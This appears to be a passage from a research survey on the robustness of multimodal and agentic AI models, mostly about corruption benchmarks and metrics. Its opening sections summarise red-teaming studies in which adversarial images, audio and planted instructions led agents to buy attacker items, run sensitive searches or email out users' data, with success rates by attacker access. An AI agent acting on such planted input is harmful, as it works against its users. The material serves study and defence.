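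The likely explanation is that the goals differ in difficulty. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model's description roughly matches the subject the attacker chose. Han and colleagues need the agent to issue one exact command. Han's images made that command more probable on unrelated models, but usually not enough to change what the agent clicked. At present, an attacker can often change how an unfamiliar model describes an image, but can reliably control an agent's actions only with a copy of the agent's model or a closely related one.

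Closely related models are common because many companies build their products on the same open models. Chen and colleagues used openly released models to compute adversarial recordings, then sent them to three commercial voice agents from Mistral and Microsoft. Success rates ranged from 14% to 98%, depending on the agent and the misbehaviour. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on the open models.

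### More room in images and sound

Malik, Naseer and Khan (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026) say that images are far easier to manipulate than text because their values vary almost continuously. Chen and colleagues describe sound as a continuous input too, and say it exposes models to new attacks. Jia and colleagues altered images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and their attack could shift each number by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255. A ten-word request has only ten words to change, and a reader can see each change.

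Attacks weaken when attackers have less room to change the input, as we would expect if room is what matters. When Han and colleagues halved the permitted shift from 16 steps to 8, success on shopping tasks fell from 93.8% to 73.2%. Chen and colleagues attacked SpeechGPT, which reduces all sound to a vocabulary of 1,000 units, and got the misbehavior they wanted in 15% to 42% of trials. Their attacks averaged over 90% on the other models, though SpeechGPT may differ from those models in other ways too.

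The extra room mainly helps an attacker avoid detection. Text can do as much damage when nobody checks it. In tests by Mousavi and colleagues, a typed sentence suggesting a wrong answer reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy to 27.4%, slightly lower than the spoken one did.

### When the model acts

A shopper who asks a model to read a price label can check the label again, but an agent that buys the item may complete the payment before anyone notices a mistake. Help Net Security quotes Forcepoint's researchers, who consider a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send emails or make payments.

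An agent that makes one wrong choice often carries it through to the end of the task. Han and colleagues found that one type of agent selected the attacker's listing in 90.0% of attacked tasks and went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Chen and colleagues induced commercial voice agents to run sensitive searches, download malicious files and email out users' information.

Asking the user for confirmation helps. In local tests, a recorded instruction to read the calendar and email its contents worked 83% and 95% of the time on two models, but 59% of the time on Voxtral Mini, which often checked with the user before sending. More reasoning is a less dependable safeguard. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing under 5% of a page's pixels misled web agents 67% of the time. Letting the agents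 reflect on their choices or explore alternatives sometimes made the attack more successful.

### How much access the attacks need

| Study | What the attacker has | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | the agent's code and model weights | the browser clicks the attacker's item | 91.9% |
| Han and colleagues | the weights of an unrelated model | the same | 4.5–23.8% |
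| Chen and colleagues | the model's weights | the model misbehaves as planned | 79–96% |
| Chen and colleagues | the weights of an open version or close relative | a commercial agent misbehaves as planned | 14–98% |
| Jia and colleagues | other, open models | the description matches the attacker's subject | 66.7% |
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | a description of the defence and up to ten tries | the agent completes the harmful action | about 92% |

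The highest success rates for hidden perturbations depend on the attacker having the model's weights. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption because many providers publish their models or close variants. That is a good argument for services built on open models, but it doesn't cover a model whose developer has released nothing similar.

Jia and colleagues provide the strongest evidence here for closed models, but their result concerns descriptions rather than actions, and the difference is large. When Han and colleagues re-ran earlier image attacks and counted only what the browser did, the best succeeded 17.4% of the time. Their own attack succeeded 91.9% of the time, but on open models well behind the leading commercial ones.

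An attacker may also have the model's weights but not know how it is defended. Malik and colleagues found that random changes to an image just before the model processes it undo much of the damage from an attack, provided that the attacker doesn't expect them. Supporters of the attacks-first view would reply that a defence shouldn't depend on a secret. The SnapGuard experiment supports them, since its attacker knew how the detector worked.

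### Whether planted instructions count

A pop-up that asks the user to sign in again isn't an adversarial perturbation, because it is neither a small change nor aimed at a particular model. It supports the claim that attackers have simpler means, since the fixed pop-ups worked about nine times in ten on undefended agents without any search.

Most documented cases are of this kind. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues list three from 2025: faint text in screenshots that the AI browser Comet processed, instructions that appear only after software shrinks an image, and small or low-contrast instructions in medical images. In *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, Davison (2026) reports another weakness to instructions delivered through images.

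The recordings by Chen and colleagues belong in both categories because they deliver an instruction through small perturbations, which the researchers computed against particular models and disguised as natural echo. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes a similar attack hidden beneath the user's own speech and background sound.

Planted instructions are therefore a good reason to put attacks first, but mostly not a reason to put small perturbations first. They also weaken the argument that an operator can stop attackers without improving the model. Registration and query limits don't stop an attacker who never uses the service, because an honest user delivers the instruction by asking about a web page or playing a video. Testing with blur and noise won't reveal the problem. Better perception may make it worse, since a model that can follow speech through noise can also pick up instructions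 that people don't notice.

### Which deployments each argument fits

The case for putting adversarial perturbations first depends on whether strangers can get material into the model's input. They can do this even with a private assistant that has one trusted user, if it reads web pages or joins meetings with outsiders.

| Deployment | Example | How well the arguments fit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, answers | transcribing a doctor's own dictation | Poorly: few attackers can reach it, and a person can check the result |
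| Open, answers | describing photographs that strangers send | Partly: attackers can search and reuse what works, but a false answer may be all they get |
| Closed, acts | voice control of machinery in a restricted area | Partly: errors are costly, but an attacker needs inside access |
| Open, acts | shopping online for a user | Well: strangers can reach it, choose the harm and profit from it |

The ability to act makes accidental errors more harmful too. An agent that misreads a blurred price can also buy the wrong thing, so this ability is a reason to put adversarial perturbations first only if strangers can influence what the agent sees or hears. The argument that attacks can be reused applies best where a service runs on an open model or a close relative of one. The argument that perturbations can be hidden matters most where a person looks at the same image or hears the same recording.

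### Data that would settle how common attacks are

The two web surveys can't answer the question for images and sound. Both searched for known phrases in text, so they would miss an instruction inside a picture and any altered product photo. Google's survey also left out most social media. About 70% of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so an agent working only from screenshots would never receive them. Both surveys also counted pages rather than visits, although a single busy page can matter more than thousands of unvisited ones.

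Companies that run agents would get better data if they used the random audit that Raff and colleagues recommend to record whether each input contained a planted instruction or a computed perturbation, whether the model acted on it, and what the loss was. If requests were affected as rarely as web pages, auditors would again need to check hundreds of thousands of requests.

Auditors can't see well-hidden perturbations, but they might catch some by running the same inputs through a second model from an unrelated family and flagging disagreements, because the images made by Han and colleagues rarely controlled models from unrelated families. Blur would also make the two models disagree, so someone would still have to examine the flagged inputs. Repeating the count of attacks every few months, and separately for agents that can spend money, would show whether attacks become more common after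 one succeeds.

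## How a corruption test is built and scored

A company can audit its inputs to find out how many arrive blurred, noisy or mistyped, but it needs a corruption test to measure how much harm the damage does. Testers take inputs with known correct answers, damage copies of them, and compare the model's answers on the originals and the copies. They make choices at every step, and some of those choices determine which of two models looks more robust.

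### Choosing the clean inputs

Running every question under every corruption takes a lot of computation, so testers often use a sample. Saxena and colleagues used 869 of the 4,329 questions in MMBench and 532 of the 2,658 in MMMU-Pro, a harder set that covers academic subjects from art to pharmacy. Each model answered every sampled question 135 times: once with the clean image, once with no image, and once for each of the 133 corrupted settings. Each model therefore gave more than 117,000 answers on MMBench alone.

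The number of questions limits how small a loss the test can detect. Under mild corruptions, an average of 1.79% of MMBench answers changed from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.74 percentage points. With 869 questions, a loss of that size for one model under one corruption has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points. A single one-point loss may therefore be due to chance, though averages over many corruptions are more reliable.

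### Choosing corruptions and severities

A program then damages the inputs at fixed strengths. For example, Saxena and colleagues saved each image as a JPEG at quality 80, 50 and 20, and rotated it by 5, 15 and 30 degrees. For random corruptions such as noise, they gave each image its own pattern but used the same patterns for every model, so no model had an easier test.

Severity levels reflect how bad the damage looks to a person, which may not match how much harder it makes the task for a model. In 30.2% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench, a stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one. Saxena and colleagues regard these reversals as real because the noise patterns were fixed. Fixed patterns don't remove sampling error, though, so some reversals between small losses are probably due to chance. Glass blur is a more convincing case, since its mildest setting did more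 harm than its strongest in all four model families.

Severity levels aren't comparable between kinds of corruption. The third level of blur, for example, isn't necessarily as severe as the third level of typing errors. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, found that models suffered more from damaged images than from damaged text. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, found the opposite. The two groups also used different tasks and corruptions, and the second group's included deleting nouns or verbs. Neither result therefore settles whether models are more vulnerable to damaged images or damaged text.

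### Checking that the right answer survives

A wrong answer should count against a model only if the original answer is still right for the damaged input. Qiu and colleagues automated this check for text. They used a language model to turn the original sentence and the damaged one into lists of numbers, then computed how similar the lists were. If the similarity fell below a threshold, they damaged the original sentence again, up to 100 times, and dropped it if no version passed. Chen, Gu and colleagues used the same check. Small changes in meaning can still pass the check. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, an inserted word turns an orange metal bowl into an old one.

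A damaged image can make a question unfair in two ways. Mirroring an image, like flipping it upside down, can change the right answer to a question about position, such as whether an object is on the left. Removing the colour leaves the answer to "What colour is the car?" unchanged but destroys the evidence for it. Saxena and colleagues tested both mirroring and colour removal but do not describe checking whether the questions could still be answered correctly. Mirroring lowered the models' MMBench scores by 6.9 percentage points, and removing colour lowered them by 3.2. An unknown part of each drop comes from questions that no model could fairly answer. Testers could find those questions by asking people to answer them from the damaged images.

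### Running the model

A corruption test should keep everything the same except the damage to the input. Saxena and colleagues used one fixed instruction that asked for a single letter. They turned off random word choice for most models, so the same input always gave the same answer. The models that reason at length before answering needed some randomness, which may account for part of the change in their answers.

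Testers also need to know whether a model uses the image at all, because if it can guess most answers from the question alone, it will lose little accuracy even under heavy blur. Chen, Gu and colleagues included a plain white picture among their corruptions. Saxena and colleagues removed the image and recorded how much accuracy fell, a difference they call visual gain.

### Accuracy drop and corruption error

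The simplest score is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy on corrupted ones, in percentage points. Answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong. On MMMU-Pro, mild corruptions turned 2.16% of answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right, so the drop was only 0.42 points even though nearly 4% of answers switched between right and wrong.

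A five-point drop might be a good result in thick fog and a bad one after a slight change in brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each model's errors with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E is the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

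The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 types of corruption. Lower is better, and a model with an mCE of 100% does about as badly as AlexNet.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any image. Relative corruption error subtracts the errors on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

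The two scores support different conclusions about several years of progress. ResNet-50, a later classifier than AlexNet, misclassified 23.9% of clean images, against 43.5% for AlexNet, so its error rate was 55% as high. Its mCE was 76.7%, so its lead was much smaller on corrupted images. Judged by relative corruption error, robustness barely changed between the two designs and may even have declined.

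The invented example below has two corruptions, each at a single severity, and a weak reference model in place of AlexNet.

| | Model A | Model B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 90% | 76% | 60% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 70% | 68% | 40% |
| Accuracy on noisy images | 80% | 72% | 50% |
| Average accuracy drop | 15 points | 6 points | 15 points |
| Mean corruption error | 45% | 54.7% | 100% |
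| Mean relative corruption error | 100% | 40% | 100% |

Model A's corruption error is 30/60, or 50%, for blur and 20/50, or 40%, for noise, so its mCE is 45%. Model A scores better on mCE, while Model B scores better on accuracy drop and relative corruption error. Model A is the better choice for images like these because it is right more often in every condition. Model B could be better if real blur is heavier than the blur in the test, since Model A's accuracy is falling faster.

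The choice of score also changes how real models rank. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B ranked first of nine models on Saxena and colleagues' relative score but sixth on mCE. They call their relative score relative corruption error, but it isn't comparable with the ImageNet-C score of that name because they divide the accuracy drop by visual gain. Their mCE values aren't comparable with ImageNet-C's either, because they replaced AlexNet as the baseline with the least accurate vision-language model on each set of questions.

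Chen, Gu and colleagues instead define relative robustness as a model's performance on corrupted inputs divided by its performance on clean ones. This ratio overstates the robustness of models that perform poorly on clean inputs. One of their adapted models scored 51.3% on a true-or-false task, where guessing gives about 50%, so corruption could hardly lower its score. They struck out the high robustness scores of such models.

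### Combining many results

An average also depends on which corruptions the testers include. Saxena and colleagues used 49, of which ten change colour or tone and one is JPEG compression. If all corruptions are weighted equally, changes to colour and tone count ten times as much as JPEG compression.

Averages can also hide a rare but very large loss. On MMBench, Molmo2-8B lost at most one point on 90.5% of the mild corruptions, the highest share of any model, but it also had the largest loss on any single setting, 33.9 points. Saxena and colleagues therefore report each model's worst drop and the share of settings on which it lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.

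### Flip probability

Users may also care whether a model keeps changing its mind when the input barely changes. For a second test, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture gradually slides, tilts or brightens. Flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes:

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{\#\{(k,t) : a_{k,t+1} \neq a_{k,t}\}}{m(n-1)}$$

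Here a with subscripts k and t is the model's answer to frame t of sequence k, and the numerator counts the steps at which the answer changes from one frame to the next. With m sequences of n frames each, there are m(n − 1) steps. If a model labels five frames cat, cat, dog, cat, cat, its answer changes at two of four steps, so its flip probability is 50%. Noisy frames have no natural order, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous one.

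Flip probability is measured without correct answers, so a classifier that gives every image the same label gets a perfect score of zero. It also suits only models that choose from a fixed list of labels. Two captions can differ in every word and mean the same thing, so a test of generative models has to compare meanings.

### Self-consistency in MMCBench

Zhang and colleagues took that approach in January 2024 with MMCBench, which tested more than 100 models on self-consistency. The models generated pictures from captions, captioned pictures, read text aloud or transcribed speech. Each corruption has a heavy and a light version. Some are far from everyday damage, such as cutting a picture into tiles and shuffling them, or keeping only its outlines.

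An encoder turns each item into a list of numbers, or vector, and the similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For pictures and captions, Zhang and colleagues produced the vectors with CLIP, an encoder trained on both images and text. Their main score compares the clean input with the model's output for the corrupted input. For example, it compares an original caption with the picture a model generated from a mistyped version.

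They found no encoder that compared speech with text well enough, so for both speech tasks they compared two transcripts. For speech recognition, they compared the model's transcript of the clean recording with its transcript of the damaged one. Most tests of recognisers instead report how much the word error rate rises. For text-to-speech, the model read the clean and damaged text aloud, and a separate recogniser transcribed both recordings.

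Zhang and colleagues multiplied the average similarity for each corruption by 100 and added up the results. The maximum score is therefore 2,300 for text (23 corruptions), 2,900 for images (29 corruptions) and 1,600 for speech (16 corruptions). The table shows the leading models at the time.

| Task | Leading model | Score | Items compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | IF XL | 652 of 2,300 | caption and image | 0.28 |
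| Image to text | CogVLM | 857 of 2,900 | image and caption | 0.30 |
| Text to speech | SpeechT5 | 2,069 of 2,300 | two transcripts | 0.90 |
| Speech to text | Conformer-Transducer XLarge | 1,442 of 1,600 | two transcripts | 0.90 |

A similarity score three times as high does not show that speech models are three times as robust as image models. CLIP is trained to rate a matching caption above a mismatched one, not to give the match a similarity near 1, so even a good caption may score only about 0.3. When Zhang and colleagues instead compared pictures drawn from damaged captions with those drawn from clean ones, IF XL's average similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and CogVLM's rose from 0.30 to 0.69 when they compared captions with captions, although neither model had become more robust. Interpreting these scores requires knowing the scores for undamaged inputs and for randomly mismatched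 pairs, and the benchmark's tables give neither.

### Hard and random samples

MMCBench scores each model on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and on 1,000 that Zhang and colleagues selected as likely to be hard. To find hard photographs, they corrupted images from a collection of 3 million, had three older models caption them, and kept the images whose captions changed most. This saves effort on pictures that no corruption affects, but it is unfair to those three models, which were also tested. Under heavy corruption, one of them, BLIP Base, had a caption-to-caption score 37% lower on the hard photographs than on the random ones. The difference was 14% for LLaVA-v1.5, which was not used in the selection.

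For text, Zhang and colleagues favoured captions whose measured meaning changed most under corruption, and gave some weight to difficult wording, complex grammar and rich description. Qiu and colleagues did nearly the opposite, discarding sentences whose meaning had changed too much. Some MMCBench corruptions change what a caption asks for. In one example, synonym replacement turns "two women" into "deuce char", and a model loses points if it can't work out that the phrase refers to women. Typing errors can also lower measured similarity without confusing a human reader, so the hard sample probably includes both fair and unfair cases.

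The selection didn't work for text-to-speech, where 13 of the 14 models scored higher on the supposedly hard sentences than on the random ones. Instability in a text encoder apparently doesn't predict which captions and sentences are hard to read aloud.

### What similarity scores miss

A model can score well on self-consistency by repeating the same mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues give the image generator Lafite as an example. It came 26th of 27 when they compared its pictures with the original captions, but first when they compared its pictures with one another. Captioning models showed the same problem. On random photographs with light damage, the small model ViT-GPT2 scored slightly higher than CogVLM when captions were compared with one another (2,169 against 2,119), but much lower when captions were compared with the photographs (551 against 886). CogVLM fell from first place to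 21st of 38 when the comparison was between captions. One likely reason is that a long, detailed caption has more that can change than a short, vague one.

A model can also lose points for sensible caution. MiniGPT v2 came last in image captioning, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its tendency to avoid captioning corrupted images. For someone trying to read a blurred medicine label, "I can't make this out" is much better than a confident guess. A fairer test would report how often a model declines and how accurate its other answers are. It should also count refusals on clean images, because a model that always declines is useless.

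Similarity scores can also be too high when one changed word matters a great deal. "Take fifteen milligrams" and "take fifty milligrams" are nearly identical by most measures of text similarity. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their text encoder responds more to overall meaning than to a few altered characters or words, and planned to look for a more sensitive measure.

Replacing the encoder with a model trained to judge quality doesn't fully solve this. *MINOS* (2025) describes such a judge for image and text generation. When its developers replaced a quarter of the text spans in other models' answers at random, the judge lowered its score for only 71.27% of the answers, although the damage was far greater than one wrong word. Where details such as a dose or a price matter, testers can check them directly.

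### Pictures and sounds from mistyped requests

Before scoring a picture drawn from a mistyped request, testers have to decide what it ought to show. MMCBench gives a model a higher score for ignoring the mistake. *Imag-Eval* (2026) includes a test of how well models write words inside a picture, where the model is supposed to reproduce a misspelling as typed. Somebody designing a sign for a shop called "Kwik Repairs" would need this. A model that silently corrects typos would therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second. In the *Imag-Eval* test, the models' lettering was much less accurate at most levels of difficulty when the request contained a misspelling. In 30% of the failures the researchers examined, the models made a different spelling mistake from the one requested.

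Qiu and colleagues avoided judging the whole picture by counting objects. They ran an object detector on pictures that Stable Diffusion, an early image generator, had drawn from clean and damaged captions, and looked for the objects in the original scene. Their missing object rate is the relative change in the number found:

$$\mathrm{MOR} = \frac{N_{\text{damaged}} - N_{\text{clean}}}{N_{\text{clean}}}$$

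Neighbouring-key typos in captions reduced the number of detected objects by 12.5%, while rewriting the captions in a casual style reduced it by 1.4%. When the detector was set to accept less certain matches, the loss from typos fell to 5.3%. Typos still did more harm than casual rewriting, but the measured loss depends heavily on the detector's settings.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) instead uses the change in CLIPScore, a measure of how well a picture matches its description:

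$$\left(1 - \frac{|\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}} - \text{CLIPScore}_{\text{perturbed}}|}{\text{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

If the score falls from 0.30 to 0.24, robustness is 80%. A poor model can still get 100% if its score doesn't change, for example if it scores 0.15 both times. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a picture that matches better after the damage also lowers the result.

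Image generators can give inconsistent results even when the prompt contains no errors. *MetaLogic* (2025) tested Flux.dev and DALL-E 3 with pairs of logically equivalent prompts. Changing the order of the items, as in "a cat and a dog" and "a dog and a cat", gave mismatched pictures 54% of the time, and more complex rewordings did so up to 86% of the time. Some mismatches were only differences in position, which the prompt may not have ruled out. Image generators also usually start from random noise, so the useful baseline is how often two pictures generated from the same prompt differ.

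*DialectGen* (2025) found that prompts in a dialect of English reduced performance by up to 38.63% for image generators and 48.17% for video generators. A dialect, like an accent, is a distribution shift, so correcting the user's spelling would not help.

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on models that generate or edit sound. *TTA-Bench* (2025) rewrites 50 requests for sounds in six ways, including random capitals, misspellings and one to three extra spaces. Extra spaces are a particularly clean test because they can't change what the request means.

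The effect of a typo depends on which word it hits, so a test that places typos at random will average harmless ones with very harmful ones. *Textraction* (2026) presents a system that isolates or cleans up the sounds described in a typed request. When its developers put a typo in every word describing the sounds, about nine words per request, the quality of the extracted sound fell by 10.0 to 12.3 dB, and 36.0% of the outputs switched. The same typos lowered quality by only about 2 dB when the task was to clean up a recording. Typos in instruction words such as "keep" or "remove" lowered it by at most 0.79 dB in tasks where those words didn't affect which sound the user wanted.

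### Speech from altered text

Text that looks normal to a person can be unreadable to a text-to-speech model. In *Pixel-TTS*, Arigala, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which have different computer codes. The ordinary model they tested had learned 75 characters and treated any other as blank filler, so each replaced letter effectively disappeared. They also replaced letters with similar-looking digits, as in "th3" for "the".

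The damage was measured by having a speech recogniser transcribe the generated speech and computing the word error rate (WER). The recogniser itself makes mistakes, with a WER of 2.47% on recordings of real people, so the ordinary model's 2.53% on clean text was about as good as the test could show.

| Text | Ordinary model's WER | Pixel-TTS's WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.53% | 2.28% |
| Lookalike letters, lightest to heaviest | 26.67–119.55% | 5.00–34.88% |
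| Digits for letters, lightest to heaviest | 15.35–101.15% | 9.87–77.18% |

In the lightest setting, each character had a one-in-ten chance of being altered. Pixel-TTS did better because it first converts each character into a small image, so letters that look alike get similar numbers. This helped less when digits replaced letters, probably because a "3" resembles an "e" less than a lookalike letter does. People rarely type lookalike letters by accident, but these letters can enter a text through copying or an attempt to evade a filter.

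Speech can sound natural even when the words are wrong. From the lightest to the heaviest lookalike damage, the ordinary model's estimated naturalness fell only from 3.97 to 3.21 on a five-point scale, while its WER passed 100%. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) therefore examines whether a model preserves the content, stays in the right language and produces stable audio. Errors in converting written text into a speakable form can cause missing words, odd pauses or a switch of language, and a listener who hasn't seen the text may not notice the missing words.

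Testers also need a baseline on correctly typed text, because ordinary numbers and symbols already cause many errors. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) tested models on expressions such as "$4.8M", "VII" and "V3.2.1". A language model compared a transcript of each recording with a human-written list of acceptable readings. The best overall accuracy was 68.7% in Chinese and 65.7% in English, so even the leading model misread about a third of these correctly typed expressions.

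Software that writes out numbers and abbreviations as words before the model reads them can introduce new mistakes. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) reports that one such program, WeText, put the word "dollars" in the middle of the decimals when it spelled out $1,890.125375. Another program correctly spelled out "SQL" as three letters, but the test's judge preferred "sequel". Using a large language model for the rewriting avoided many of these problems, but some errors remained.

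## How much vision-language models lose on degraded images

Vision-language models lose little accuracy on most kinds of degraded image but a great deal on a few. The most detailed recent evidence comes from VLM-RobustBench (Saxena et al., March 2026), which tested 11 open models with up to 30 billion parameters from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). The main results cover the nine models that answer immediately and leave out the two that reason at length first.

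On clean images, the nine models answered 85% to 91% of MMBench questions correctly, but only 31% to 42% of questions on MMMU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. Averaged over all 133 corrupted settings, each model's MMBench accuracy fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

### A few very large losses

| Change to the image | Average accuracy drop on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Enlargement by a factor of six | 30.7 points |
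| Strong elastic distortion (warping, as if on a rubber sheet) | 25.3 |
| Strong zoom blur (overlapping copies at different magnifications) | 11.7 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion, as in a photographic negative | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Mild solarisation (inverting only the brightest pixels) | 5.6 |
| Brightness reduced to a tenth | 1.6 |
| Automatic contrast adjustment | 0.0 |

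How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it will lower a model's score. An image at a tenth of its brightness looks almost black, but this darkening lowered the models' scores only a fifth as much as mild glass blur did. Darkening a finished image is a milder test than taking a photograph in dim light, though, because it adds no grain. Strong shot noise, which imitates that grain, lowered scores by 12.9 points for Gemma and an average of 12.4 for the InternVL models, compared with 5.1 for Qwen and 5.6 for Molmo.

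Heavy JPEG compression did almost no harm. At the lowest quality tested, the Qwen models lost 0.3 points on average and the InternVL models lost 0.6. If the damaged images in the earlier expected-loss example were heavily compressed instead of blurred, a 0.3-point drop would cause 1,500 extra errors a day. Attacks would then do more damage overall if each error they caused were more than about 17 times as harmful as an ordinary one, compared with 450 times for blur.

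Saxena and colleagues describe current models as strong on meaning but spatially fragile, because the largest losses come from resizing and warping. Of the 1,197 combinations of model and setting on MMBench, 58 lowered the score by more than ten points, and 38 of those involved changes they class as spatial or resampling. The other 20 include inverted colours and heavy noise, so the description is only partly right. It also fits some spatial changes badly, since rotation and shearing weren't among the five most harmful corruptions for any model on MMBench at any severity.

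Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy on five of the 133 settings. The smallest InternVL3.5 model lost that much on 13 settings and the largest on 12. The Qwen comparison is a somewhat weak test of size, since the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

The largest losses may be due to cropping. Enlargement was the most harmful change for every model on MMBench, and it caused Molmo2-8B's 33.9-point loss. Saxena and colleagues do not say whether their program kept the whole enlarged picture or cropped it back to its original size. An encoder that resizes every picture to a fixed size would shrink a whole enlarged picture back to something close to the original, so the loss should be small. Cropping after a sixfold enlargement would leave only a thirty-sixth of the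 picture. The average drops of 3.2, 15.7 and 30.7 points at the three strengths look more like the effect of cropping, which would have made many questions unanswerable for anyone.

### Visual gain

When a model can guess many of the answers from the questions alone, the image adds less accuracy, so the same drop in accuracy removes a larger share of what the image adds. Saxena and colleagues account for this with a relative score, which divides the drop by visual gain, the accuracy a model loses when it gets no image.

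For example, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% without images, so its visual gain was 48.2 points. Sixfold enlargement caused its largest drop, 30.2 points, which is 63% of that gain. Its accuracy on the enlarged images was 60.0%, only 18.0 points higher than without images.

At the strongest severity, corruptions took away a larger share of the visual gain on MMMU-Pro (13.0%) than on MMBench (9.7%), even though the models lost far fewer points on MMMU-Pro. They had less to lose there, because the average visual gain was only 11.9 points, against 46.7 on MMBench. The smaller loss in points is therefore not good evidence that reasoning makes up for poor vision.

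The two models that reason before answering are a better test of whether reasoning compensates for image degradation. Reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on clean MMMU-Pro images from 35.2% to 50.0%, but it also raised the average drop on degraded images from about 0.5 points to 3.8, and the worst drop from 9.0 to 23.1. This may be because the reasoning version extracts more information from the image and so loses more when the image is degraded. It was still more accurate on degraded images, averaging about 46%, against 35% for the version that answers immediately.

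The share of visual gain lost can exceed 100%, because a damaged image can leave a model less accurate than no image would. The image may suggest a wrong answer where the model would otherwise have guessed. The share is also unstable when visual gain is small, since a difference of a few questions in the denominator changes it a lot.

### The patch hypothesis

Saxena and colleagues suspect that the worst losses come from how encoders divide images into patches. During training, an encoder learns which arrangements of pixels within a patch make up an edge, a corner or part of a letter. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and elastic distortion bends lines, so the patches no longer look like those the encoder learned from. Darkening changes all the pixels together but leaves edges in place.

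The hypothesis fits the damage done by glass blur and warping, but other results count against it. Inverting the colours also leaves every edge in place, yet it lowered scores by 10.1 points. JPEG compression alters fine detail within small blocks of pixels, yet it barely lowered scores. Familiarity could explain both results, because training images include many compressed photographs and few negatives. It could also explain the harm from vertical flips. Both explanations could be partly true.

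An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by scrambling pixels only within patches in one set of images and only across patch borders in another, with the same total change in each. If patches matter as Saxena and colleagues suggest, the two sets should harm performance by different amounts. Researchers could also train encoders on the same images with different patch sizes, plus one encoder without patches. If the patch explanation is right, the harm from a distortion should depend on its size relative to a patch. If all the encoders did equally badly on glass blur, and all recovered after seeing it in training, familiarity would be the better explanation.

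People would also have to answer the questions from the damaged images, to show whether the encoder misread a detail or the image no longer contains it. The one-pixel resizes tested by Lin and colleagues avoid this problem, since the models could often still transcribe the correct value. Their result supports the broader idea that how an image is laid out inside the system matters, though it concerns tiles and the grid of patches more than the contents of each patch. *Res-Bench*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, offers another way to isolate the effect of resizing, with 14,400 test samples that vary in resolution.

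### How much could be chance

The 1.1-point margin of error mentioned earlier, for a typical mild corruption on MMBench, comes from a formula that works for any drop. Suppose a corruption turns a share h of a model's answers from right to wrong and a share g from wrong to right. With n questions, the 95% margin of error on the drop is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{h+g-(h-g)^2}{n}}$$

Saxena and colleagues appear to have used fewer questions than the 869 from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro that they describe. They report a clean score of 31.5% for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, which isn't possible with 532 questions, since 167 right answers would give 31.4% and 168 would give 31.6%. The clean MMMU-Pro scores of all nine models fit a total of 324 questions. On MMBench, the detailed scores for Gemma fit 853. They don't explain the difference.

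| Result | Drop | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Typical mild corruption, one model, MMBench | 0.7 points | ±1.1 |
| Typical mild corruption, one model, MMMU-Pro | 0.4 | ±2.1 |
| Mild glass blur, Qwen3-VL-8B, MMBench | 8.2 | ±2.4 |
| Sixfold enlargement, Qwen3-VL-8B, MMBench | 30.2 | ±3.4 |

Chance can't explain the large losses. It would also be unlikely to make mild glass blur the most harmful mild corruption on MMBench for eight of the nine models and the second most harmful for the ninth. For small drops, averaging over the nine models only partly reduces the effect of chance, because they all answered the same questions and an unrepresentative sample would affect them all.

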